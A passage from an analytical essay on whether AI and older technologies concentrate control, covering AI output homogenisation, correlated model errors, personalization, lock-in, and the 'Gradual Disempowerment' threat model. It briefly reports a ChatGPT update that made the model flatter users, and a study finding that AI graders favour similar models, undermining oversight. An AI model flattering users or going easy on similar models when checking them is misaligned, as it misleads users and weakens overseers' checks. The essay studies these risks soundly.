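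He starts by observing that things have so far spread widely by copying a fixed structure, such as the code of a website. He expects AI to remain only mildly creative for a while, but to become so cheap, fast and reliable that people build it into everything. Such software can turn informal instructions into a finished product on the spot. Makers could then distribute the instructions, and each recipient would get a different product.

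He compares imposing a universal language on all of society, so that strangers can talk to each other, with supplying translation tools good enough for local languages to flourish. He wants the second approach for almost everything. An economics textbook would become a set of ideas and pointers, from which software would write a separate book for each reader, with examples from art history or finance. A building regulation would state an aim, such as that 90 percent of new houses should withstand a once-in-a-century disaster, and software would check whether each builder's plan was adequate for the area. Even a scientific theory of something like power could take a different form in each discipline.

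This is a serious answer to Scott, whose foresters and tax officials simplified the world because they couldn't attend to all its detail. If Sahil is right, critics have blamed scale for a uniformity that came from a shortage of attention, and the pressure toward uniformity should weaken as machines become able to attend to more.

### Things people have to share

Sahil's best examples are things everyone can have a separate copy of, such as textbooks, which can differ from person to person without inconvenience. He also imagines communities keeping their own calendars, based on tides or the moon, while software matches people who want to meet. That might work for meetings between two people. But the American railroads adopted standard time because a train leaves at one moment for all its passengers. Software could translate the timetable into any calendar, but someone would still have to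 decide when the train leaves. The same is true of a dam, a court's verdict or a limit on pollution. Translating a shared decision into people's own terms doesn't give them a say in it.

Uniform rules are also easy to check. New Zealand tried something like Sahil's building regulation, but without the software. Its Building Act of 1991 led to a national code that stated what a building had to achieve, such as keeping out moisture, and let builders choose how. Many homes built over the following years leaked and rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Untreated timber and fashionable designs without eaves also contributed. But an inspector can easily see whether a wall matches a drawing in a rulebook, while judging whether an unfamiliar wall will stay dry for fifty years takes expertise that many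 councils lacked. AI might supply that expertise, but the homeowner would then have to trust the AI and couldn't compare her wall with a standard one.

A reader of a sympathetic account of Sahil's work similarly objected that if everyone's programs are custom-made, it becomes harder to trace what caused a harm and to hold anyone responsible.

There is also some evidence that the translator leans towards English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined the internal layers of Meta's Llama 2 models as they processed words in other languages. When a model translated a French word into Chinese, for example, its middle layers often favoured the English word before the final layers produced the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model works with concepts closer to English than to other languages. This might affect translations of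 words about family or honour, though it needn't distort a word like "flower".

### Attention in whose service

A reader of one of Sahil's posts asked whether a dangerous AI would lack sensitivity. It seemed to him that a superintelligent system with bad aims would be extremely sensitive to context, "just in the service of its own goals". A con artist, for example, pays very close attention to his victim.

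This objection exposes an ambiguity in what the proposal means by "sensitivity." Sahil says he means it in the human sense, as when a friend notices what would help you in particular. If sensitivity includes wanting the person to thrive, then a sensitive system can't be oppressive by definition, but cheap computing doesn't supply that kind of sensitivity. If it means detecting and responding to detail, then cheap computing does supply it, but it can serve anyone's purpose. Live Theory's forecast that cheap computing will make systems sensitive relies on the second meaning, while its hope that those systems won't be oppressive relies on the first.

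Email already illustrates the difference. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) reported a sharp rise in promotional messages. He thinks they come from people asking an AI to find some 500 writers and bloggers and send each a customized email. He finds these messages worse than an ordinary mass mailing because they dishonestly make a stranger's advertisement look like it came from an interest in his work. The sender has adapted to each case, as Live Theory recommends, but has given hardly any attention to any of the recipients. Such emails may not even differ much from one another. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that many founders now write to him in the same "hard-hitting journalistic style", which he takes as a sign of AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan and Graham are both giving impressions of their own inboxes, and neither conducted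 a study.

Sahil would probably object to such emails too. He warns against spamming people just because generating text is easy, and he wants AI to stay in the background while it adapts what the sender wants to what the recipient wants. Sloan would then have his own software, which could reject the message. So the proposal depends on whether recipients, rather than senders or platforms, control the software that adapts things to them. A commenter on Sahil's first post predicted a flood of mediocre "shovelware", such as thousands of AI-generated e-books. Something like it was already appearing in 2023, when Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day.

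### Fine sorting as a form of control

Companies and governments have treated people differently on a large scale for years. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compare Scott's bureaucracies with the algorithms that now classify people. Machine learning can use much narrower categories than a bureaucracy. Netflix sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and a viewer's choices move her from one to another. Farrell and Fourcade argue that both systems come from the same impulse to exert control, although bureaucracies make people more alike, while algorithms rank them and make them compete.

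Their most useful point is about how people respond to being sorted. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people put in a category may accept it, dispute it or change its meaning, and officials then have to adjust. This requires people to know their category. But an algorithm can assign someone to an unnamed group, track how she reacts and reassign her without her ever knowing.

Credit in the United States shows that people can lose a shared grievance when lenders judge them individually. Until the 1970s, lenders openly considered race, sex and marital status, and refused loans across whole neighbourhoods, mostly Black ones, a practice known as redlining. Anyone could see the pattern on a map, so residents of those neighbourhoods had a grievance in common. Campaigners led by Gale Cincotta of Chicago used it to win a 1975 federal law that made lenders disclose where they lent. After Congress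 banned open discrimination, lenders turned to scores that estimate each person's risk. A low score feels like a private failing, and two people with the same score may have nothing else in common. Some newer models use signals as obscure as the average battery level of the applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that such scores avoid blatant discrimination but can hide racial disparities and sometimes spread them.

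They give little space to what borrowers gained. The Federal Reserve reported to Congress in 2007 that credit scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, and that scores predicted default within every major demographic group. A woman whom a bank manager refused in the 1960s because she was divorced would not have wanted that visible category back. But finer sorting need not benefit everyone equally. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared machine learning with older statistical models on millions of American mortgages, and found that the newer methods predicted default better but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit.

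The essay claims that these systems have "transformed our moral intuitions" about authority and truth, which is more than its evidence supports. One reader noted that if this had already happened, it would be hard to explain the resistance to algorithms that the essay describes, from professionals and European regulators among others. Another saw a conflict between sympathy for Scott, who distrusted expert categories, and sympathy for experts who are losing authority to machines. A possible reply is that an official's categories and a platform's can both be oppressive, and that people have more experience of fighting officials.

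Fine sorting affects how hard control is to contest more than how far it reaches. A film recommendation controls very little, but a credit score matters much more. A hidden score is worse than a bad public rule because the people it scores can't find one another. Uniform treatment allows someone to say that she got less than her neighbour.

### Do today's models make people more alike?

Sahil's forecast and the fear of uniformity both imply predictions about current AI. If abundant machine attention produces variety, then answers and texts should differ more from person to person as people use AI. Most of the evidence so far suggests they become more alike.

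The largest study of the models' own output is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users, such as requests for a story or a slogan. In one test they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. They also compared different models' answers to 100 open-ended questions, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical. The average score between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from competing companies in the United States and China often gave the same answer, sometimes in the same phrases.

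A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how alike people's answers are. For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave people and a range of models standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an object. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were, even after adjusting for differences in answer structure.

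Training probably explains a good deal of this. Developers train models to predict likely text from largely overlapping collections of documents, then tune them to produce answers that human raters prefer. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that tuning makes a model's answers less varied. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that the automated judges developers use for tuning were least accurate on answers about which people disagreed. A model that learns from such judges will drift toward what most raters find acceptable. Tuning a single model for everybody repeats the old problem with general rules, because it favours what people's tastes have in common.

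Similar mistakes across models are a more serious problem than similar metaphors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, showed in theory that firms can all end up with worse hires if they adopt the same algorithm, even an accurate one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, measured how often more than 350 models failed together. On one widely used set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also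 found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. When one model graded another's work, it favoured models similar to itself, so using a rival's model as a check provides less protection than it seems to.

The effect on one person can be large. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will reject her about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they all use the same model, all five will reject her in one case in five. Each employer is as accurate as before, but she has lost her alternatives, which is one of the conditions for totalizing control. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. But Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024) showed in a theoretical model that when employers all rank applicants the same way, more of the people who are hired get their first choice,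 and people able to send out dozens of applications have less of an advantage. Concentration among AI developers would move real systems closer to using a single model, but the Kim study suggests that having many developers is only a partial remedy.

### What happens to people's own work

These studies measured models without people. The best-known experiment with people is by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), who asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Six hundred readers rated the stories, and those by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8 percent higher for novelty than those written without help. The writers who had done worst on a creativity test gained most. But stories in the assisted groups were more similar to one another, by roughly a tenth in the group with one idea.

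Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed a set of brainstorming experiments and also found that ideas from people using ChatGPT were usually less varied as a group. When participants were asked to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan, nine who didn't know each other each named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

The sameness also favours some people's habits over others'. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States, write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some of them received suggestions from a model as they typed, and the model tended to propose pizza and Christmas. The Americans saved more time than the Indians, who often had to correct the suggestions, and the Indians' writing moved toward American style. No one at the company that made the model intended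 this. The effect is mild, since participants could reject any suggestion, but it resembles what happened to villagers whose arrangements could not be recorded on the map.

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) got a different result in an experiment with more than 800 people in over 40 countries. Participants in brainstorming sessions saw earlier ideas before adding their own. When many of those earlier ideas came from an AI, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. These participants saw a mixture of human and AI ideas, whereas every writer who asked for help in Doshi and Hauser's experiment drew on the same source. Whether AI narrows or widens a group's ideas seems to depend partly on how people encounter the AI's suggestions.

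Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) tested this by repeating the story experiment, but with story ideas generated through ten AI "personas" that had different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and favourite genres. Ideas from any one persona were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.92, but ideas from different personas averaged only 0.20. People who wrote from this mixture produced stories that were collectively as varied as those of people who had no help. So a single model can produce varied ideas if someone asks for them. The earlier experiments produced uniform stories because everyone used the model's default settings, which most users probably never change.

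### What personalization changes

Personalization is the obvious way to move away from the defaults, and companies have a commercial reason to offer it. It can plausibly make writing somewhat less uniform. An assistant that knows its user grew up in Chennai may be less likely to suggest Christmas. But who benefits from personalization depends on its purpose.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) measured this for prices. ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site, charged its business customers a standard $99 a month. An experiment with different prices showed that the best single price would raise profits by 55 percent, and that pricing separately for each customer, based on a few facts customers gave at sign-up, would raise them by a further 19 percent. More than 60 percent of customers would pay less under the tailored prices than under the best single price. But customers as a group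 would lose, because the company would use what it learned about each one to capture more of the difference between what the service was worth to them and what they paid.

So far, tailoring arguments to individuals has added little to a system's power over what people think. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Giving a model information about the person made it more persuasive by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack in facts and evidence, helped much more, so the arguments that persuaded people were mostly ones that would have worked on anyone.

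Users of a personalized system also share one underlying model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, among other changes. The praise was tailored to each user's plans, but all the conversations had changed for the same reason in the same week. Users could still adjust the assistant's tone in their settings, but they had no say in what the company had trained it to aim for, and most could not have known that anything had changed until other people began posting their conversations.

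## Can control grow when nobody intends it?

OpenAI did not intend to make ChatGPT flatter people, but the episode only weakly supports the idea that control can grow without intent, because OpenAI noticed the problem and could easily undo it. A case where nobody wanted the outcome and it lasted anyway would be better evidence.

### Moses's bridges

Winner's best-known example is one of deliberate control. Robert Moses built many of New York's parks, highways and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s without winning an election. Winner wrote that Moses had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black people, who relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach, his favourite park. If that is right, Moses built his prejudice into the overpasses, which outlasted him.

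The story comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that this was the purpose of the low bridges. Shapiro said Moses reasoned that a later politician could easily change a rule against buses but could not easily tear down a bridge.

Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the bridges explain very little. Caro's only other witness was a planner who measured one of them with a yardstick decades later, found a clearance of eleven feet at the curb, and inferred the motive. More importantly, American parkways generally banned buses and lorries. Joerges found one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Long Island also had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads, so people without cars could still reach the beaches, though Moses had vetoed a branch line to Jones Beach itself. Steve Woolgar and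 Geoff Cooper treated the tale as an urban legend and cited a timetable for buses that ran to Jones Beach. Joerges responded to them in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999).

Joerges's evidence casts more doubt on whether the bridges kept people from the beach than on whether Moses meant them to. A ban on buses made low bridges unnecessary, but someone who feared that a later government would lift the ban might still have wanted them. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on similar roads north of the city. Moses's bridges had an average clearance of about nine feet, and the others about ten. This supports Shapiro's account, although it can't show that the bridges kept anyone from the beach.

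Writers still use the bridges to think about newer systems. For example, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) discuss them before analysing social media algorithms. But an algorithm's owner can change it quickly, so its effects depend more on what the owner wants now than on what a builder wanted decades ago.

### The tomato harvester

The tomato harvester is almost the opposite case, because its effects are clear and nobody seems to have planned them. Jack Hanna, a tomato breeder at the University of California, Davis, developed it with the engineer Coby Lorenzen. According to de la Peña (2013), they had little money and no research assistants well into the 1950s, and their colleagues found their failures "highly amusing". Growers had little reason to care about the machine while the Bracero Program, which brought in Mexican farm workers on temporary contracts, gave them cheap labour.

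That program ended in 1964, and growers then mechanized quickly. Science for the People, a magazine published by radical American scientists, reported that the machine-picked share of California's tomatoes rose from 1 to 95 percent in six years. The same change had taken 30 years in cotton.

The price of the machine explains why most growers left the business. Winner reports that it cost more than $50,000 and saved $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand. Suppose it saved $6 a ton and an acre produced 25 tons, about the Californian yield in the mid-1970s. A farmer with 20 acres would save $3,000 a year and need nearly 17 years to recover the price, even without interest. A farmer with 300 acres would save $45,000 a year and recover it in little more than a year. Small growers could have shared a machine or hired a contractor, but everyone's tomatoes ripened at about the same time.

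Winner reports that the number of growers fell by about 85 percent by 1973. *Contradictory Impacts*, from the Henry Ford museum in Michigan, gives a similar figure of 82 percent by 1971. It also notes the argument that mechanization may have saved California's industry, since the state was growing 85 percent of the country's processing tomatoes by 1980.

I see no reason to doubt that Hanna and Lorenzen simply wanted a machine that could pick tomatoes. But an outcome can be unintended and still foreseeable. Anyone who knew the machine's price could have worked out which farms it would suit. When critics objected, university officials replied that accepting their argument would mean giving up all research with any practical use. That was an exaggeration, since the university could also have worked on cheaper machines for small farms.

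### Techniques that call for more techniques

Ellul had a general theory of why changes like this continue. *Technique and Control*, an introduction to his work, explains that each technical advance depends on earlier ones and makes later ones possible. Each success also creates new problems, and people look for technical solutions to them.

The tomato harvester fits this quite well, because each change it led to solved a real problem, and nobody had to decide whether the changes as a whole were a good idea. The machine crushed soft tomatoes, so Hanna bred tougher ones. It cut down the whole plant, so all the fruit had to ripen at the same time, and growers began to spray a chemical to help. It also picked up soil and green tomatoes, so workers rode on the machine to sort them, until electronic sorters replaced many of these workers in the 1970s.

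Ellul went further and claimed that technology "maps its own route" and ultimately depends only on itself. *Technique and Control* faults him for playing down the businesses and governments that pay for innovation. The American army paid for one of the first electronic computers to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Early printers looked for new things to print because they had debts and overheads, while churches and states used the press for their own purposes. Similarly, bruised tomatoes lead to tougher varieties only if somebody expects to profit from the change.

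People also sometimes solve a problem by giving up a technique, as many countries did when they banned the insecticide DDT from farming. Ellul could reply that a ban, with its inspectors and laboratories, is itself a technique, since he used the word for any efficient method. But under that definition, no event could count against his theory. His mechanism describes well how one change can lead to another, but it doesn't show that the series can't stop.

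### When the means change the ends

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the process in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. He noted that the tomatoes bred for the mechanical harvester were hardier but less tasty. Growers and canners had wanted a cheap way to pick good tomatoes, and ended up judging a tomato partly by whether a machine could pick it.

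Winner thought that large organizations actively look for missions that suit their equipment and encourage people to want what they can supply, as Beniger's miller did with his oatmeal. A modern example is a social media company that sets out to keep friends in touch. Friendship is hard to measure, so the company tracks how long people stay on the site. After a few years its engineers are working to increase that time, and they promote whatever holds people's attention, including posts that make them angry.

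Reverse adaptation matters for the argument about intent because a system built with good aims may end up changing those aims. But goals can change for good reasons too. A hospital that buys a scanner starts to look for diseases it used to ignore, because it can now find them. To show that reverse adaptation has happened, one has to find out what people wanted before the system existed and whether they would still prefer it.

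### Lock-in

The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur explained in the 1980s how people can get stuck with a system that none of them would choose again. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same records software. A rival product would save each of them $2 million a year, and switching costs $5 million. A hospital that switches alone can't exchange records with the other ninety-nine, which costs it $3 million a year, so it loses $1 million a year on top of the cost of switching. If they all switched together, each would recover its $5 million in two and a half years, but each hospital sensibly keeps the old software because it would lose money by switching alone.

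Harmful lock-in is hard to document. David's famous example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived although a better layout existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence that the other layout was better was poor, and that its inventor, August Dvorak, had been involved in some of the trials.

Even very strong lock-in can end. Sweden drove on the left until September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right overnight, although about 83 percent of voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum. Drivers could not have made that change individually. A national government had to coordinate it, so ending lock-in may require more centralization. Lock-in also explains only why a system lasts, and a free system can be as hard to change as an oppressive one.

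### Selection by competition

Competition can explain why control grows as well as why it lasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on an argument from the political scientist Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Dafoe thought that people can make uncompetitive choices for a while, but that economic and military competition limits which choices survive. This would help explain why a study of one workshop over ten years shows people making choices, while a study of several countries over two centuries shows the countries all moving the same way.

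A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 1 percent of organizations use software that tracks every minute of their employees' day. Suppose also that the number using it grows 10 percent more each round than the number without it, because the users expand while others copy them or close. A round might be a year. If a share p uses the software in one round, the share in the next round is

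1.1p / (1.1p + (1 − p)).

The ratio of users to non-users starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 every round, so users become the majority in round 49, when 1.1ᵗ first exceeds 99. The software is used by less than 10 percent of organizations after 25 rounds, 52 percent after 49 and 93 percent after 75. Nobody tried to make it universal, and every manager might have preferred a world without it.

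The result depends on assumptions that often fail:

- **The advantage may fade.** If it shrinks by a twentieth every round, because rivals find other ways to keep up, the software never reaches 7 percent of organizations.
- **Regulation may reduce it.** A tax that cuts the advantage from 10 percent to 2 percent delays the majority from round 49 to round 233. A tax that removes it keeps the share at 1 percent.
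- **Some organizations have slack.** A public library with a fixed budget or a family firm without debts may not have to match its rivals. If half of all organizations are like this, the software can't spread beyond the other half.
- **Organizations may agree not to use it.** This works as long as everyone keeps the agreement. If one organization in a thousand breaks it and nobody stops the software from spreading again, users become the majority after 73 rounds, only 24 later than before.

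California's tomato harvest switched to machines much faster than this. For the machine-picked share to rise from 1 to 95 percent in six years, the ratio of machine-picked to hand-picked tomatoes had to more than triple each year. The growth of farms that already had machines can't explain that on its own. Other growers must have bought machines or quit in large numbers. The most likely reason is the end of the Bracero Program, so the speed of the change probably depended heavily on a political decision about migration.

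The evidence for competition among states is better. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, which gives governments more rivals to worry about. This supports Dafoe's mechanism and implies that the pressure varies.

Examples of societies that opted out of a technology are less reliable than they look. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan, at peace and mostly closed to foreigners, gave up firearms and went back to swords. Joerges cites a review by the historian Conrad Totman, who found that the evidence supported neither the motive nor the outcome Perrin described. *No True Scotland* collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies and argues that more paths were possible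 than people assume. It also considers the objection that such cases may be a poor guide to the modern world, where competitors are in much closer contact.

Competition favours whatever helps an organization grow, which is not always control. Trist's self-organizing coal miners produced more than the men whom managers coordinated. Software that tracks every minute of the working day will be a handicap if the best workers leave the companies that use it. So we should expect competition to increase control only where control helps an organization grow.

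### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think AI will change incentives, even if no AI wants power and AI's abilities don't jump suddenly. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think a more important reason is that none of these systems has been able to run without people. If AI can do what people do, that protection disappears, and deliberate action becomes weaker too.

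Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave much less other work for people to move to.

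Several pressures would encourage companies to replace people with AI. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than its rivals. Training an expert takes years, while software can be copied. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but few such rules cover AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them will train for it, so employers will need the AI more.

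Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. People might stay well off, through shares or government payments, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. Or AI companies might outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. The paper includes a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages during the early years of AI would not be evidence against the theory.

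The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful it can become. If software writes, recommends and even reads much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading after it stopped benefiting people. An early example given for this argument is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models, including one of Meta's, behave in a similar way. The harm was small, but the character persisted without anyone deciding to preserve it.

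States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was one reason rulers became more responsive to their subjects. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for surveillance, policing and administration would depend much less on its citizens. The paper compares such a government to a state funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore the public more easily because they don't need its taxes.

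### Why the three might reinforce one another

A healthy part of society may be able to correct the others, as when governments regulate companies or voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the parts needing correction can also influence the healthy ones. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public opinion.

They also argue that fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes the companies that own it to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and the citizens need its payments. If they protest, it can threaten to stop paying. Similarly, a government given the power to protect people from manipulative AI content can use it to influence what voters read. If voters instead get more direct power over the government,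 whoever shapes the culture gains more influence over policy.

I think the point about dependence is the best part of the paper, because it explains why sensible reforms might fail. But the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread improvements as well as harm. Voters who still have influence can use the government to restrain companies, as they did with Chicago's grain elevators. The links make things steadily worse only if something pushes all three in the same direction, and in the paper that is mainly competition. So the argument depends on the same conditions as the worked example. The paper says that limits on AI would work poorly unless many countries adopted them, and describes them as mostly stopgaps.

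### Objections to the AI version

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the paper together with a similar theory by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which small harms from AI accumulate until some event triggers a collapse. It points out that such theories assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because if AI stops short of replacing people in even a few essential jobs, the workers in those jobs could have the kind of power that coal miners and railwaymen once had.

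Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slower change from AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate what AI can do in principle from how organizations use it, which they expect to change over decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. Their claim is mainly about how fast people will put AI models to use, so rapid progress in the models since then does not refute it.

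Slow adoption does not refute gradual disempowerment either, because the theory describes a slow process. A slower pace does give people more time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether human supervision is a competitive handicap. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI is often bad for business, and the history of self-driving cars gives their view some support. In 2023 a robotaxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a little over a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. But a car accident is easier to notice and to blame on someone than software that is slightly unfair to a million job applicants, so a company with such software may never face consequences.

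The comparison with oil states is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did make countries less democratic after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money as well as on whether the state needs its citizens' taxes. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries with strong institutions before AI arrives may be much safer than the theory implies.

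Owning shares in AI companies might also protect ordinary people by giving them income, and perhaps influence, without having to work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to industrialists. This is a fair warning about owning the wrong assets, but the aristocrats lost power slowly, and many of them stayed rich.

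Others may doubt the premise that present institutions serve people fairly well. In a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) found that average citizens had little influence independent of the wealthy and organized interests. Critics later noted that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of those questions. If Gilens and Page are even partly right, people have less influence to lose than the theory implies, but they are also less able to defend what they have.

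Parts of this process are also intentional. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as "unintentional" and involving many agents, and places much of the risk management downstream, in how society integrates AI and supports people who lose their jobs. But executives who lobby against regulation act deliberately, even if they don't want humanity to lose control. As with the harvester, people can foresee parts of an outcome that they don't intend. If a few companies end up with most of the power, "takeover" may be a more accurate word than "disempowerment".

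Direct evidence is still limited. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or values, or leading the user to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when users discussed personal matters such as relationships. The risk seemed to be growing over time, and users rated the riskier conversations more highly. So people may willingly choose some of what harms them, as the theory predicts. But the study measured the potential for harm within conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over governments or the economy.

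To test that larger claim, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. The tracking would have to start early. In the worked example, fewer than 10 percent of organizations have adopted the practice halfway through the time it takes to reach a majority, and an observer then could reasonably conclude that little was happening.

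## Do systems designed to be decentralized stay that way?

Tracking AI's share of major decisions will take years. A quicker test of whether control can grow against people's wishes is to look at older systems whose builders tried to prevent it. The designers of the internet and Bitcoin tried to keep anyone from taking charge, whereas the engineers behind the tomato harvester didn't want to concentrate farming but didn't try to prevent it. If power became concentrated in the internet and Bitcoin anyway, then good intentions are not enough to prevent it, even when they are built into the design.

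None of these systems runs most of anyone's life, so they are evidence about centralization and not about total control.

### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels left the German Social Democratic Party in 1907, frustrated by the gap between its revolutionary talk and its cautious policies. In *Political Parties* (1911), he asked why a few people end up running organizations committed to democracy. He concluded that organization itself leads to oligarchy ("Who says organization says oligarchy") and called this an iron law.

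Michels attributed this to the demands of running a large party rather than to its leaders' motives, according to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*. A large party has to decide things quickly, can't easily consult its members and needs people who work for it full-time. Those people gain skills and knowledge that the members lack, so they are hard for the members to replace. The blog post *The Iron Law of Oligarchy* quotes Michels as writing that leaders at first emerge spontaneously and work unpaid, then become professionals, and end up "stable and irremovable". His claim that the people who make binding decisions become permanent goes further than Engels's, which was only that joint work needs such decisions.

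Critics such as Robert Dahl objected that Michels used "oligarchy" for too many things. The entry lists ten, including a paid staff, which is compatible with democracy, and leaders who put their own interests first, which is less compatible. Seymour Martin Lipset and Giovanni Sartori made the more important objection that parties compete for votes, so leaders whom their own members can't remove still have to please people who could vote for someone else. Michels gave this competition little weight, and later, when he had come to admire strong leaders, he saw little difference between losing an election and losing a revolution.

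### The study of 683 wikis

A wiki is a website that its readers write. Wikis should be a hard case for Michels's law, because the software lets a community appoint as many administrators as it likes. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law on wikis hosted by the company Wikia. They ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top 1 percent and discarded those with corrupted records, which left 683. The typical one had 218 contributors and 7 administrators, who can delete pages and block users. The records covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

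They made three predictions about what would happen as a wiki gained contributors, and all three held:

- **Fewer new administrators.** When a wiki had 2.7 times as many contributors, other things being equal, the odds that it would appoint an administrator in a given week were 0.81 times as high. Appointments happened in about 2 percent of weeks, so this would be a fall to roughly 1.6 percent.
- **More administrators' edits on policy pages.** These are the pages where a community writes its rules. Edits there by everyone else did not increase.
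- **More reversals.** Administrators undid more of the edits made by experienced contributors, which suggests that the two groups wanted different things.

The second and third effects are much smaller than the paper's text implies. Shaw and Hill write that a 1 percent increase in accounts goes with 3 percent more policy edits by administrators and 5 percent more reversals. But they measured both the number of accounts and the outcomes on a logarithmic scale, so their coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045 imply increases of about 0.03 and 0.05 percent. Doubling the number of accounts would go with about 2 percent more policy edits and 3 percent more reversals. Shaw and Hill acknowledge elsewhere that these effects amount to fractions of an edit per week.

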